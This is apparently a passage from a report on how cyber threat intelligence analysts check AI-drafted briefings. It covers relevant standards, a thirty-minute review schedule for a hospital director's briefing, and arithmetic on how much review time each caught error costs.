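| Don't avoid difficult judgments | Makes an unfounded forecast | Assess the risk to hospitals from any attacker who uses these devices |

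The last row corrects the cautious edit from the start of the report, which deleted the forecast. An analyst who removes every risky statement can leave the director with no basis for planning.

Every distributed version of a covered product must contain sourcing information, but ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements* warn against exhaustive lists of sources. Federal News Network reports that a newer standard, from December 2024, also covers how analysts cite AI-generated reporting, including the output of generative models. According to MeriTalk, the standard tells agencies to minimise sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data.

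*Intelligence Analysis Standards* (2026), from the International Association of Law Enforcement Intelligence Analysts (IALEIA), explicitly covers cyber threat intelligence. It requires teams that use AI to have human oversight, document the model's limitations, pay attention to automation bias and make their work traceable and auditable. Analysts must also label opinions and keep them out of the factual part of a report, and peers must review the product. These are sound aims, but a manager could claim to meet most of them even if the reviewer never read the draft.

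Government analysts don't have a settled method either. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* treats verifying that model-written summaries meet Directive 203 as an open research question. A commentary in The Cipher Brief calls for community-wide standards for using AI tools in analysis.

### A daily briefing in thirty minutes

Suppose the hospital director expects a one-page briefing at nine. The model finishes its 25-claim draft at half past eight, and one analyst is on duty. A colleague in the SOC can spare ten minutes. Software has already attached passages to the claims where it could and flagged the rest.

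| Minutes | What the analyst does | What the step rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–6 | Reads the main source with the draft closed, and notes what happened, who did it and what the director should do | Experiments on small tasks, with mixed results |
| 6–11 | Searches for anything newer, starting with the vendor's own notices | Reasoning; Biro's physicians missed omissions, but nobody tested a search as the remedy |
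| 11–13 | Opens the draft, marks where it differs from her notes, and cuts minor items she can't check | Reasoning |
| 13–22 | Checks the three claims that would most change what the director does | Reasoning, and the arithmetic of limited time |
| 13–22 | Meanwhile, the colleague answers one key question from the sources, without seeing the draft | The second-reader arithmetic; no test on briefings |
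| 22–28 | Corrects the text and signs off the facts, the assessment and the recommendation | Reasoning, with some support from workplace records |
| 28–30 | Logs each decision with a short reason | Reasoning |

In the Slate Heron case, the analyst learns in the first six minutes that the security firm named nobody, and her search turns up the November notice. She has found both errors before reading the draft, so she can use her three checks on other claims. Three random checks would have had a 12% chance of catching any particular false claim among the 25.

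Cutting the text is the quickest step. If she reduces the page to eight claims, three checks cover more than a third of them, and the director has less to read. ODNI's directive allows this kind of compromise, since it makes timeliness a separate standard and lets analysts apply the standards in a way that suits the production timeline. If she still hasn't confirmed an important claim at nine, she can label it unconfirmed and promise an update. She shouldn't skip the reading or the search to polish the prose.

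Planted errors, audits and the briefings that juniors prepare without AI are best scheduled for quieter times than the morning. A small team can probably manage only one planted error or one audit per week.

### Does the checking cancel the time saved?

Review procedures sometimes take up all the time that an AI draft saves. Google's analysts saved an average of one minute by editing a drafted summary instead of writing it, and any of these procedures would use up that minute. For a text that short, the analyst may as well write it herself.

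Reviewing an AI draft can still save time on a full report. The analysts whom Chen and colleagues describe typically needed several hours for one incident. If a briefing takes two hours to write unaided, a 30-minute review plus ten minutes of a colleague's time saves 80 minutes. But part of that saving comes from reading less, and a briefing produced this way will probably be shallower.

Analysts can also estimate how much extra review time it takes to catch each additional flawed draft. Suppose the procedure takes 25 minutes longer per draft than a quick read and raises the share of flawed drafts that the analyst catches from 20% to 60%. If 10 drafts in 100 are flawed, she catches four more of them in about 42 extra hours, or roughly ten hours each. If only 4 in 100 are flawed, each additional catch takes about 26 hours.

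Ten hours of review is a reasonable amount of time to spend catching an error that would have left three hospitals open to ransomware, but far too much for one that would have put the wrong month on a background note. As models improve and flawed drafts get rarer, each error takes more review time to find, so the case for checking every draft thoroughly gets weaker. The case for checking the few that could do serious damage stays strong for much longer, because a director will act on a wrong update notice however rarely the model makes that mistake.
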